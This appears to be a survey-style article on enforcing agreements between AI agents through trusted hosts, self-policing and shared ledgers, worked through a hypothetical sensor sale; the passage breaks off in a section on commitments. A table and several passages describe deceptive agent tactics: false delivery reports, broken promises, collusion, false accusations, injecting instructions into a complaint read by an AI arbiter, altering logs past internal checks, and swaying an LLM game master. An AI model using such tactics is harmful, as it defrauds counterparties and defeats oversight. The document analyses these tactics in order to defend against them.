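# Environment-enforced and agent-asserted rules in agent-to-agent protocols

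## What it means to enforce a rule between agents

A software agent is a program that takes a goal from its owner, chooses steps towards it and carries them out. Many agents now run on large language models, and firms use these agents to buy, book and negotiate. The agent on the other side of the deal often belongs to another firm. Agent-to-agent protocols give the two a common message format, but a common format does not make either agent keep an agreement. Designers have proposed three ways to enforce agreements: a trusted system that checks what the agents do, rules that the agents state and enforce among themselves, and a shared record that every party checks for itself.

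### One sale, run three ways

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on a sale of 500 temperature sensors for $10,000, with delivery within five days. The sensors are worth $12,000 to the buyer and cost the seller $8,000 to supply, so each firm gains $2,000 if both keep the agreement. But one firm has to go first. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep both the money and the sensors, gaining $10,000 instead of $2,000. If the seller ships first, the buyer can keep the sensors and pay nothing.

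If the sale relies only on promises, "goods follow payment" is an **agent-asserted rule**, which holds only as far as the agents declare it, follow it and police it among themselves. The seller may well ship, perhaps because it wants the next order or because its owner told it to deal honestly. But at $2,000 of profit per order, future orders outweigh the $8,000 gain from cheating only if the seller expects more than four of them. Splitting the shipment into ten instalments reduces what either side can steal to a tenth, but one side must still pay or ship first in each instalment.

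Computer scientists call the missing guarantee fair exchange. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022), following Asokan (1998), defines an exchange as fair if, at the end, either each player has the item it expects or neither has learned anything more about the other's item. The paper credits Pagnia and Gärtner (1999) with showing that two parties cannot have this guarantee without a third party.

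Suppose a host holds the buyer's $10,000. When the carrier scans the parcel at the buyer's door, the host pays the seller; if five days pass without a scan, it returns the money. The rule is now **environment-enforced**, meaning that a system outside the agents checks it and can refuse an action or attach a penalty to it. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) considers a host that takes in both sides' items and redistributes them, and judges this foolproof but extremely demanding, because the host has to work on every exchange. The usual way to reduce that work is an "optimistic" protocol. The agents trade directly, and an agent that has sent its share and received nothing alerts the host, which then makes the other side comply. The host does less work, but it needs real leverage over both firms, and the protocol depends heavily on whether complaints are true.

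In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a host called the Coordinator checks the form of each message and the sender's authority, applies the workspace's policy, passes accepted messages on and appends them to a log. The paper acknowledges that everyone in a minimal deployment has to trust the Coordinator. Signatures and linked log entries make it harder for a compromised Coordinator to alter past entries unnoticed, but somebody still has to run it securely.

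For the last run, both firms hold copies of a ledger, an append-only record of signed entries that nobody can alter without detection. The buyer's agent locks the $10,000 in a smart contract, a program on the ledger that holds assets and releases them when its coded conditions are met. As *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) explains the idea, the program takes over the third party's role and the blockchain maintains and executes it, so nobody has to trust a single entity. "Goods follow payment" has become a **jointly verified rule**: each party checks it for itself against a record all of them hold, with no single trusted arbiter. (An arbiter is the party or program whose verdict decides whether an action is valid or a complaint succeeds.)

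*CoordX Types* (2026) presents a rule system for shared records, which differs from a host in where the check runs. The paper contrasts this system with LLM-X, a message exchange for personal agents. In LLM-X, a gateway checks each sender's access token and the format of each message, and a central engine applies the decision rules. In CoordX, every party checks the signature and the rule from the bytes it holds. This joint checking means that a CoordX rule cannot read a clock, whereas the LLM-X exchange can apply a deadline. Enforcing the sale's five-day limit therefore requires something outside the record.

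A ledger cannot verify on its own that a delivered box contains sensors, so it depends on an oracle, a source that reports outside facts to it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a design for airline and hotel bookings that faces a similar problem. A hotel's agent has to allocate a room before confirming it, but a signed confirmation is worth little unless something ties it to the hotel's actual inventory. The paper's coordination layer ran in a sandbox, and the paper does not claim a measured benefit from the shared record.

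### Stating, checking and applying the consequence

Enforcing a rule involves three jobs: stating the rule, checking whether an agent has kept it, and applying the consequence. In a sale between two agents, the agents can write the delivery terms while the carrier's scanner checks delivery and the host holds back the money. That rule is environment-enforced even though the agents wrote it, because the label depends on who checks and who can act on the result.

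To apply the rule "goods follow payment" to the sale, the terms must also define what counts as payment and what counts as delivery. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, builds a formal account of institutions on the philosopher John Searle's "counts-as" rules, which have the form "A counts as B in context C". For example, a carrier's scan at the door might count as delivery. If the terms don't say whether a scan at the warehouse next door also counts, whoever checks the rule has to decide that part of it.

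A monitor can miss violations even when the rule is clear. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, imagine three robots serving six offices under a rule that no robot may enter an occupied office. Cameras cover only three of the corridors. Two robots enter an occupied office through corridors without cameras, and a monitor that relies only on observed actions finds no violation. Criado and Such reconstruct the unseen moves from the seen ones, which increases the number of violations the monitor detects. They also distinguish between knowing which forbidden act an agent performed and knowing only that it broke some rule. A host that sees money arrive but no parcel leave often knows only that something went wrong, and cannot tell whether the seller, the carrier or the buyer was responsible.

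*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a model of sanctioning that combines institutional, social and self-enforcement. If a seller defaults, for example, the marketplace might fine it, other buyers might boycott it, and the seller's own agent might issue a refund unprompted.

### Prevention and sanctioning

A rule between agents can be enforced by **prevention**, which makes a forbidden action impossible, or by **sanctioning**, which allows the action, then detects and penalises it. Researchers on multi-agent systems call prevention "regimentation", and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes it as closing some of the paths that events in a system could take. Regimentation eliminates violations but takes away some of the agents' autonomy. For example, a host that never releases money before a delivery scan stops the seller from taking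 it early, but also stops a buyer who wants to pay early to help a seller short of cash.

Prevention works only on actions that pass through the checker, such as releasing a payment. The host cannot stop a warehouse worker from packing gravel, so that kind of conduct can only be sanctioned. Suppose the seller gains $8,000 more by cheating than by selling honestly. If the arbiter catches cheating with probability *p* and takes a penalty *F*, cheating becomes unprofitable on average when *p* × *F* exceeds $8,000. An arbiter that catches half of all defaults therefore needs a penalty above $16,000. If the only penalty is a refund of the $10,000, the arbiter must impose it in more than four out of five defaults to deter cheating.

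This assumes a seller that weighs costs against gains. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) caution in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a language-model agent acts from a prompt and a profile, does not fear punishment and may not remember it. They therefore use findings on human deterrence to guide what they test, but do not assume that those findings carry over to agents.

### What the agents are, and what their protocols carry

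*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the working cycle of a language-model agent. The agent receives a task in ordinary text, "thinks" by generating text that breaks the task into steps, acts by calling tools such as a web search or a payment function, and observes the result before repeating the cycle. Older software agents worked from beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had written out. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language-model agent's behaviour comes largely from knowledge inside the model, which is a black box. A buyer could in principle read an older seller agent's program to learn whether it would ship after payment, but could not learn this from a language model's weights, which the seller would be unlikely to share anyway.

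A protocol is a set of conventions for the format, order and meaning of messages. Agents had protocols long before language models; KQML, from the early 1990s, defined operations such as "ask" and "tell". A protocol ensures that the receiver can interpret "shipped" as the sender meant it, but does not ensure that anything was shipped.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of two current protocols that recur in this subject, connects an AI application to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes a host application that runs one client for each server it uses. A server can offer tools (functions to execute), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates). The seller's agent might check stock through an MCP server attached to the warehouse database. MCP covers the exchange of context and does not dictate how an application uses what it receives. It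 is widely adopted, and in July 2026 the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file in which an agent lists its identity, skills, network address and how callers must prove who they are. A Task is a job that one agent hands to another, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". Messages carry the conversation, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the buyer's agent sees the card and the task's changing state but not the seller's tools, memory, model or plan. When the state changes to "completed", the buyer is relying on the seller's claim that the task is done.

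The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that shopping and merchant agents can use it from product search to order fulfilment. Payment authorisation runs in a separate protocol, AP2. The firms therefore have to add the sale's central rule, that payment comes before delivery. Sander and colleagues, who classified nine protocols, list policy enforcement among the field's research gaps.

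### What a digital signature proves

To sign a message, an agent combines it with a secret key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. If the seller's agent signs "500 sensors, $10,000, five days", the seller cannot plausibly deny the offer later, and the buyer cannot change 500 to 600 undetected.

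The signature does not make the statement true. A signed "shipped" message is false if the warehouse sent nothing, even though the signature ties it to a particular key. Nor does the signature show that the agent had authority to sell, that no thief has copied the key, or which firm stands behind it. Some other source has to connect the key to the firm. The literature on A2A is imprecise on this last point. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed Agent Cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", while Ghumare, writing for the same foundation, holds that signing secures the card's integrity but does not settle identity. Ghumare's reading is safer, because a stranger can generate a key, write a flattering card and sign it correctly.

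### Why one owner's guardrail does not reassure the other

A guardrail is a control meant to keep an agent from doing harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who also designed the CoordX rule system, classify guardrails by where they sit. Some are trained into the model. Others surround a single agent, as prompts, monitors and filters. A third kind sits at the interaction point, where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs the agent controls the training and the filters. Their example is safeagents, a local program that checks an agent's tool calls and blocks those it finds unsafe. It protects the owner from the agent, but the owner can switch it off, and the other party gets no record to check.

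Suppose the seller assures the buyer that its agent runs a strict honesty filter. The buyer cannot see whether the filter exists, whether it ran on this order, or whether the seller recently changed it. A perfectly obedient agent would not help either, because it would cheat the buyer if the seller told it to.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, close part of this gap. The agent's developer runs a public guardrail program inside a protected area of a processor, with the private agent loaded into it. The hardware records a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement that ties the fingerprint to the response. The user compares this fingerprint with that of the published code. In simulated attacks, this check caught all 10 altered guardrails, all 100 altered statements and all 100 altered responses. Running inside the protected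 area slowed the guardrail and the agent's responses by 25 to 38 per cent.

The user learns only that the guardrail ran. One of the guardrails in the experiment caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a malicious developer can study the public code to find outputs that the guardrail misses. The user must also trust the cloud provider whose hardware signs the statement. In the sensor purchase, a guardrail that runs correctly still only filters what the seller's agent writes, and can't ensure that the seller ships the goods.

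### What a deceptive agent can do

A deceptive agent seeks an advantage by misstating who it is, what it can do, what it did or what it will do. The deception may come from the model or from an owner's instructions, but the other party suffers the same loss either way. Each kind of deception undermines a different guarantee.

| Move | In the sensor sale | Guarantee it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Misstate identity or skills | A newcomer trades under a known wholesaler's name, or advertises stock it lacks | That the buyer knows whom it deals with, and that a penalty or bad record reaches the right firm |
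| Misreport events | The seller reports a dispatch that never took place | That the checker's facts match the world |
| Break a promise | The seller takes the money and ships nothing | That an agreed rule binds without outside force |
| Accuse falsely | The buyer receives the sensors and reports them missing | That penalties fall only on rule-breakers |
| Collude | The seller and the carrier agree on a fake scan | That witnesses, votes and ratings are independent |
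| Attack the checker | The seller bribes the host, breaks into it or plants instructions in a complaint that an AI arbiter will read | That the verdict follows from the rule |

These moves affect the three designs differently. A broken promise ruins a sale that rests on promises alone, while a host or smart contract that holds the money can remove most of the profit from breaking one. A false delivery report works against all three designs, because the host and the contract act on the report and have no way to check the parcel. Attacks on the checker do most damage where one checker decides everything. With a shared record, the attacker has to corrupt the rule itself, the oracle, or enough of the parties that maintain the record. Several moves become easier when identities are easy to create, because one owner can pose as twenty satisfied customers, or drop a disgraced name and return under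 a new one. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

False accusations deserve more attention than they usually get, because they turn penalties meant for broken promises against honest agents. The arbiter that catches half of all defaults needs a penalty of about $16,000 to deter cheating. An honest seller makes $2,000 on a sale. If buyers can win false complaints on more than one honest sale in eight, the expected penalty exceeds that profit, and the seller does better to leave the market. Raising the penalty to deter cheating therefore lowers the rate of false complaints that an honest seller can survive.

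## The case for a trusted environment that checks every action

A host that can prevent a forbidden action does not have to weigh deterrence against the harm of false complaints. Supporters of a trusted environment want that advantage for as many actions as possible. They argue that nobody can inspect an agent's motives, so safety should depend on limiting what the agent can do.

### Judging actions instead of motives

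The case for checking every action predates language models. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, start from open systems, which anyone may join with an agent written in any language for any purpose. Some agents will be self-interested and some may be fraudulent, so a designer cannot assume they will follow the rules. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Open Systems*, accept that agents exist independently of the environment, which "cannot control their internals, but only filters the actions they attempt". They borrow the economist Herbert Simon's comparison with a market, where people can trade Brussels sprouts regardless of what goes on in each trader's head.

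Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies the same reasoning to buildings where tenants, owners and utilities each have an AI agent that can influence the heating. Training can give one model good dispositions, but it does not affect the agents that other firms built. A separate system can enforce rules on all the agents while they run. Ghoroghi argues that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone" and therefore wants both training and enforced rules.

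For language-model agents, the argument has a practical appeal because a firm can replace the model behind its agent and a check on payments will still work the same way. *Institutional AI* (2026), a recent governance framework that builds on this older work, lists among its foundations the idea that institutional structures should operate independently of how each agent is built. But that independence has had little testing. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports that earlier researchers claimed it followed from how their systems were designed and at most verified it formally. Its literature search found no earlier study that changed the agents' internals inside a lasting simulated world and measured whether the guarantees still held.

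### How an electronic institution runs a market

The most developed version of the design is the electronic institution, a software counterpart of an auction house or a stock exchange. In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005) describe such institutions as defining the rules of the game in a society of agents. The standard example is a Spanish fish market, where traders register, sellers deliver their fish, an auctioneer runs the sale and the parties settle up, in that order.

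Esteva and colleagues illustrate the parts with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Each agent takes a **role**, which determines its permissions regardless of the agent's identity. Traders first enter a meeting room, where a trade manager matches traders interested in the same goods. They become buyers or sellers when they move to a trading room.

Each room is a **scene**, a meeting with a fixed protocol. The designer draws it as a graph in which the nodes are states of the conversation and each arrow between them carries either a message form or a time limit. A message form has blanks for the sender, the receiver and details such as the price. The designer can attach conditions that refer to earlier messages. For example, after a round of bidding, a buyer may accept only the lowest offer. The scene sets how many agents may play each role and when they may enter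 or leave. A larger map shows which roles may move from one scene to another.

Esteva and colleagues write a running scene as a triple ⟨ω, A, B⟩, where ω is the current state, A is the set of agents present with their roles, and B is the list of values that earlier messages have filled in. A message is valid if it matches an arrow leading out of ω and meets that arrow's conditions, given B. A valid message moves the scene to the state at the end of the arrow and adds its values to B.

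AMELI is the program that runs all this. It reads a specification from a graphical editor called ISLANDER, so the same software can run a fish market or a hospital. Every outside agent gets a **governor**, a small program that handles all its dealings with the institution. Suppose a buyer wants to bid:

1. The buyer's agent sends the bid to its governor, the only part of AMELI that it can reach.
2. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager, the program in charge of that trading room.
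3. The scene manager checks the bid against the current state and the conditions.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the state and sends the bid to the governors of the agents it is meant for, which pass it on.
5. If the bid is invalid, it goes no further, and the buyer's governor reports the failure and the reason.

In their demonstration, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order zero units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the message, and BIGWire's governor told it that the action had failed.

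Governors also track obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, one rule adds "must pay" to the buyer's list of debts, and another removes it once the payment message arrives. In the sensor sale, the designer would draw the arrow "release $10,000" only from the state that follows the carrier's scan. A seller that asked for the money earlier would be refused, whatever its reason for asking.

However, blocking a forbidden action is much easier than making an agent perform a required one. Ceballos, Noriega and Cantu (2010), in *Dispatching Agents in Electronic Institutions*, point out that the platform could not force an agent to act, move it to another scene or shut it down. A scene could therefore wait indefinitely for an agent that was absent or stalling. Their remedy is a "dispatcher" that invites idle agents to fill a missing role and creates new ones if necessary. That helps when the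 institution lacks staff of its own, but no substitute can ship the sensors for a seller that has decided not to. Time limits help more, because they let the host refund the buyer after five days. A neutral mediator could also carry out both sides of an exchange, but the agents would first have to hand the exchange over to it.

### What a referee does with an illegal move

Games are the cleanest test of the design because a game engine can check every move against complete rules. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which leading language models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. In chess, the model receives the position and the move history but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the software reports only that the move is invalid. The model then gets three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail.

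Another framework came out of a NeurIPS 2025 competition to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that the four games treat illegal actions quite differently.

| Game | Framework | What follows an illegal or unreadable action |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Game Arena | Three retries without an explanation, then a loss |
| Poker | Game Arena | One retry, then the engine checks or folds for the player |
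| Werewolf | Game Arena | Retries up to a limit, then the player forfeits the turn |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | MindGames | One retry, then a loss |
| Codenames (giving one-word clues) | MindGames | An illegal clue ends the game as a loss |
| Secret Mafia (finding hidden enemies) | MindGames | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the engine silently corrects invalid moves by the doctor or detective |
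| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | MindGames | The engine enters "cooperate" |

These choices can decide who wins. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. The organisers concluded that the rankings for this game mostly measured the ability to survive other players' mistakes.

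The engine recorded no errors in the prisoner's dilemma because it counted every unreadable answer as cooperation. A player's formatting mistake could therefore give a defecting opponent five points and leave the player with none. A marketplace must also decide how to count a garbled reply when it asks an agent "Do you accept this delivery?", and treating the reply as a yes favours the seller, while treating it as a no favours the buyer.

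A rejected action is also weak evidence of bad intent. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models at Chinese chess and recorded how often each lost by sending an invalid move or no move. Mistral Large 3 lost 1.1 per cent of its trials this way in the "sighted" setting and 93.8 per cent when the benchmark restricted what it could observe. The model had not become less honest between the two settings, so a host that fined agents for every rejected message would fine confused agents along with dishonest ones.

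Explaining a refusal can reduce that confusion. *Where Reliability Lives* cites an experiment with SWE-agent, a coding agent whose editing tool rejected invalid edits and described the error. The agent did worse without that check. AMELI's governors also give reasons, but the chess software doesn't because it is designed to test the players. In a market, an explanation helps honest agents correct their orders but also reveals the exact limit to dishonest ones.

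Even perfect enforcement does not make an agent good at serving its owner's interests. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), two small language models played a new strategy game. About 98 per cent of their decisions were malformed or illegal when they answered in free text. When the software let them choose only from legal moves, they made no invalid moves but still lost every game to a simple rule-based player and most games to one that chose at random.

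Many actions have no complete rulebook. Concordia, a software library for simulating social life with language models, handles them with a game master, modelled on the storyteller in Dungeons & Dragons. As *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) explains, an agent describes in ordinary English what it intends to do. The game master, also a generative model, decides what happens and issues an "event statement". It also settles conflicts between agents attempting incompatible actions. Quantities that must stay consistent, such as an agent's money, are stored in separate "grounded variables". In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which used Concordia to simulate an economy, the game master worked out how each action changed these variables, recorded the changes and checked that they were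 valid.

A game master can handle far more than a chess engine can, but a language model makes its rulings, and an agent may be able to influence them by describing an attempted action as though it had already succeeded. One way to limit this is to have agents pick their actions from multiple-choice lists, as they did in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), another Concordia study.

Games and simulations also make the design look more reliable than it would be in real transactions. In a game, a parcel has arrived if the game master rules that it has. The host of a real sale can only record that somebody scanned a label, which doesn't prove that the parcel arrived.

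### What a perfect referee still permits

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate freely, then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. A computer can work out the results without error. Each army or fleet has a strength of one, and each supporting unit adds one. The stronger side wins, and equal forces block each other.

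The negotiations have no such referee. England and France might agree to keep their fleets out of the English Channel, and France might then order its fleet from Brest into the Channel. The order is legal and the rules do not forbid breaking a promise, so even a flawless engine carries it out if nobody contests the move. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite Cicero, a 2022 agent that reached human-level play in this game by combining a language model with strategic reasoning.

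The prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES* shows how much an agent can gain by breaking a promise that the environment doesn't enforce. In each of five rounds, three players chat and then privately choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. Two players who cooperate get three points each, and two who defect get one each. If all three promise to cooperate and do so, each earns six points a round. If one breaks the promise and defects against both, it earns ten and the other two earn three each. Only the player with the highest total wins. The engine checks the choices and adds up the scores, but it does nothing with the chat. One team found that its trained agents ended up always defecting, which earns each player two points a round when all three do it.

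In Werewolf, the software that runs the game even protects the players who lie. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and have to pass as villagers. The software attaches a list of permitted readers to every event and delivers the event only to them, so the werewolves can message each other privately while they lie in public. Any restraint on lying comes from the models. Several MindGames teams found their models reluctant to lie outright when playing the mafia in a similar game, which the organisers attribute to training that rewards truthfulness.

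A trusted environment can enforce a promise once the agents restate it as a rule about which actions are allowed. Developers could easily add the rule "No French fleet enters the Channel before 1903" to a Diplomacy engine, but the engine couldn't enforce a promise to "stay friendly" because it doesn't specify which moves are forbidden. Similarly, the environment can enforce the terms of a sale by holding the buyer's money until delivery.

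No such rule can catch a lie about facts that only the liar knows. The sensors cost the seller $8,000 to supply, but its agent could claim a cost of $11,000 to push up the price, or claim $13,000 and lose a sale that would have benefited both firms. Ghoroghi cites a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about trades like this, where each side's valuation is private. In general, no set of trading rules can at once make honesty each side's best policy, complete every worthwhile trade, cover its own costs, and leave both sides willing to take part. The host has to give up at least one of these aims, however reliably it enforces its rules.

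### Who gets the last item

Suppose two buyers each order 500 sensors and the warehouse has only 500 left. Both orders are valid, so checking validity does not tell the host whom to serve. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, studied this problem with simulated agents moving around a grid. All the agents choose their moves from the same snapshot of the grid, and the environment then has to settle any conflicts. They compared five ways of doing so:

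- processing the requests one at a time;
- refusing everyone who wants a contested place;
- always favouring the lower identification number;
- drawing random tickets;
- rotating priority between the agents.

The experiment covered all 720 possible orders of six agents' requests in eight situations under each of the five policies, for a total of 28,800 trials. When the environment processed requests one at a time, the order alone changed the result. Identical requests for contested places led to four different final arrangements. When agents in a line each tried to move into the place the one ahead was leaving, there were six possible final arrangements, because an agent whose turn came too early found the next place still occupied. Under the other four policies, with any tickets or priorities held fixed, each situation had only one outcome, regardless of order.

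No policy in the experiment broke a movement rule, so an auditor who checked only whether each move was legal would have found nothing wrong, even though a different agent could win each time.

Refusing all the contenders removes the effect of order, but it can keep many agents from reaching their goals. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31 per cent reached their goals in the time allowed, compared with 90 per cent under random tickets. In a task where four agents had to visit a shared spot and return home, none finished under refusal, while all four did under the other policies. Favouring the lower number did slightly better than tickets at the doorway, with 92 per cent, but it can give one agent a lasting advantage. In 1,000 draws between four contenders, tickets produced 254, 273, 224 and 249 wins, though Chen and colleagues do not treat that as proof of long-run fairness.

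A deceptive agent could exploit most of these policies. If the host serves requests in order of arrival, an agent can gain an advantage through a faster connection or a friend on the host's staff. If the host refuses all contenders, an agent can block a rival by requesting whatever the rival wants. If the host draws tickets at random, an owner who registers three agents against a competitor's one has a three in four chance of winning each draw. The host therefore has to control who may register as well as how it settles conflicts.

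The experiments used scripted agents. Chen and colleagues also examined 5,379 proposals from language-model agents in earlier runs and found no valid requests competing for the same place, so their results do not show how often such conflicts would arise in practice. But the effect of processing order does not depend on what produced the requests. Checking requests separately is also not always safe. An older version of their software compared each request only with the original snapshot and overbooked the resource in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity. Ghoroghi expects a related problem in buildings that share limited heating or electrical capacity, where approving requests one by one would encourage agents to rush to claim it first.

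### Actions that never reach the checker

The design assumes that every relevant action passes through the environment. Most monitoring systems assume something similar, which Criado and Such consider too strong. Observation costs money, so traffic authorities put speed cameras only at selected spots. Some offences also happen out of view, and only their effects can be observed. The authorities cannot watch a black-market sale, but they may notice the seller laundering the proceeds. Likewise, a cash bribe for a fake delivery scan would never pass through the host.

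The environment must also be hard to bypass. Inside AMELI, an agent can speak to the others only through its governor. But the firms behind the agents still have telephones and email, so two bidders can agree to keep the price down and then submit bids that pass every check. A host cannot prevent that conversation, but it can control whatever it physically or legally holds, such as the buyer's money or the switch on a heating system. If the checker sits between a decision and the machinery, a forbidden command does not run. Ghoroghi makes a similar point about penalties, which matter to agents only if they value something the institution controls.

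Blocking a command may not achieve the rule's purpose. A system can refuse a command that its model predicts would make a room too cold, but the room may still get too cold because of the weather or a fault in the model. Ghoroghi therefore wants a tested fallback for every refusal and monitoring after every approval. Similarly, in the sensor sale, the host saves the buyer's $10,000 by withholding payment, but the buyer's factory still has no sensors.

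### Trusting whoever runs the environment

AMELI enforces whatever specification its operator loads. Its designers present this as an advantage, because changing an institution takes only a new file. But the traders then depend on the operator not to change the file in its own favour. The scene managers that apply the rules run in a private layer that outside agents cannot reach.

Logs offer some protection. Chen and colleagues recorded simulated runs in a chain of entries, each linked to the previous one by a digital fingerprint, and then deleted, duplicated, swapped or altered records. An independent replay caught all 1,332 corruptions when the checker had kept its own copy of the final entry. Without that copy, all 144 logs that they had cut short at the end of a step passed as complete. In all 12 further tests, editing the log's descriptive data and recalculating the fingerprints also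 got past the internal checks. A host that stores both the log and the final entry can therefore change the log undetected, unless the buyer and seller keep their own copies of that entry.

Ghoroghi accepts that a checker can be wrong, and asks who will audit it and what an agent can do after a mistaken refusal. He argues that an imperfect court is still better than no court. That is persuasive if the errors are honest mistakes, but less so if the host can profit from its decisions or an attacker can take control of it, because prevention puts many traders' assets under one operator. A seller that cheats on one order gains an extra $8,000, while a host holding the payments for a thousand such orders could take $10 million.

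## The case for agents that state and police their own rules

A host can steal the payments for a thousand orders only because the buyers have given it their money. Supporters of agent-asserted rules would leave the money with the traders and let them judge each other's conduct. The agents would make promises to each other, check whether their partners keep them, and stop dealing with partners that don't.

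### Markets without a common owner

A host needs authority over every firm it governs, and in an open market there may be no one with that authority. The buyer and seller may each refuse a host that the other owns. Even a neutral host may have no authority over the carrier or the factory that supplies the seller. The firms must also agree to use a host, and no host enforces that agreement, so they must rely on each other's word at least once.

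Central checks also take a lot of resources. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describes central enforcement as impractical in large, highly distributed systems and proposes that agents supervise one another instead. The buyer's staff open the parcel anyway, so the buyer, unlike a host, learns what it contains without extra work.

Rules also need exceptions. A driver who speeds to get a badly injured passenger to hospital breaks the law, but few people would want a car that prevented it. Lawmakers can't list every emergency in advance, so they keep the speed limit simple and let a police officer or judge excuse the driver. In the sensor sale, a flood might close the port on day four, and the buyer might prefer sensors on day seven to a refund on day five. A host that enforces the five-day limit exactly would cancel a sale that both firms still want, while the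 two agents could extend the deadline in two messages.

A designer can write some exceptions into a rule. *An Agent-Centric Perspective* gives an example in NPL(s), a programming language for norms. An agent called Alice must finish a task within three seconds or be fined, unless she is in an emergency. But somebody still has to decide whether the emergency is real, and a dishonest agent will claim one whenever that benefits it more than keeping its word. The argument from exceptions is therefore strong when both parties want the exception, as they might after the flood, and much weaker when only one of them does.

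Agents may also be able to change rules faster than designers can. *An Agent-Centric Perspective* adopts a sanctioning model in which one component detects conduct that a norm covers, and another judges it and chooses a sanction. Other components apply the sanction, check whether earlier sanctions worked, and use the results to rewrite the norms. Agents with these components could discover in the morning that small fines don't prevent late deliveries and agree on larger ones by the afternoon. But the new rule may simply favour the agent that drafted it.

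### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

Agents that make their own rules need a language in which a promise means the same thing to both sides. The two best-known attempts, KQML and FIPA ACL, defined messages by the sender's state of mind. In KQML, according to the reference list *Basic informative performatives*, a "tell" message indicates that a sentence is in the sender's "virtual knowledge base". An "achieve" message indicates that the sender wants the recipient to want to make something true.

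FIPA ACL came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry standards body. In FIPA's definition of "confirm", the sender believes a statement and intends the receiver to believe it too. The later standard, FIPA (2002), gives each type of message a formal precondition and an intended effect. When the seller answers an order with "agree", the precondition is:

Bᵢα ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼα ∨ Uifⱼα)

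Here *i* is the seller, *j* is the buyer, and α stands for "*i* intends to ship once the stated condition holds". Bᵢα means *i* believes α. Bifⱼα means *j* already believes either α or its opposite, and Uifⱼα means *j* leans one way without being sure. The seller may send "agree" only if it believes that it intends to ship and does not believe that the buyer already has a view on whether it does. The intended effect is that the buyer comes to believe α.

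This definition does not oblige the seller to ship anything. A seller that sincerely intends to ship when it sends "agree" but later changes its mind has used the term correctly. The definition also rules out some ordinary bargaining. Traders often close a deal by repeating terms they both already know, but the precondition forbids a sender from repeating what it believes the receiver already accepts.

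Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, raises the more basic objection that a standard needs a test for whether a program conforms to it. Anyone can check a message's format, but nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to a program, so nobody could check whether it used the messages properly. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, similarly argues that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents with different designs. If the seller sends "agree" and ships nothing, the buyer cannot tell whether the seller lied or later changed its mind, so a deceptive agent can always claim that it was sincere.

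Wooldridge's own solution keeps knowledge but defines it by the states of a program. An agent knows a fact if that fact holds in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent has the same memory and is at the same place in its program. This makes it possible to prove from the code what the agent knows. Wooldridge also adds two messages that KQML and FIPA ACL lacked. "Commit" guarantees an action before some condition becomes true, and "refrain" rules an action out until then. A seller's program uses "commit" correctly if it knows, in this sense, that it will ship before the deadline.

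The proof requires the seller's code, written as explicit steps, so it is little help with a language-model agent. Bădică and colleagues also point out that these agents talk to each other in ordinary language, which is flexible but prone to the misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to reduce. For example, "We'll ship on Friday" could be a forecast or a promise.

### Commitments that others can check

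Singh instead defines messages by their public consequences. A bidder who raises a hand at an auction owes the price, whatever the bidder was thinking. Similarly, a message between agents can create a commitment that one agent (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor). Researchers often write this as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). In the sensor sale, the commitment would be C(seller, buyer, $10,000 paid, 500 sensors delivered within five days).

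| Event in the sensor sale | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer and the buyer accepts | Created: the seller must deliver if the buyer pays |
| The buyer pays | In force: the seller must deliver within five days |
| The sensors arrive on day four | Discharged |
| Day five ends without a delivery | Violated |
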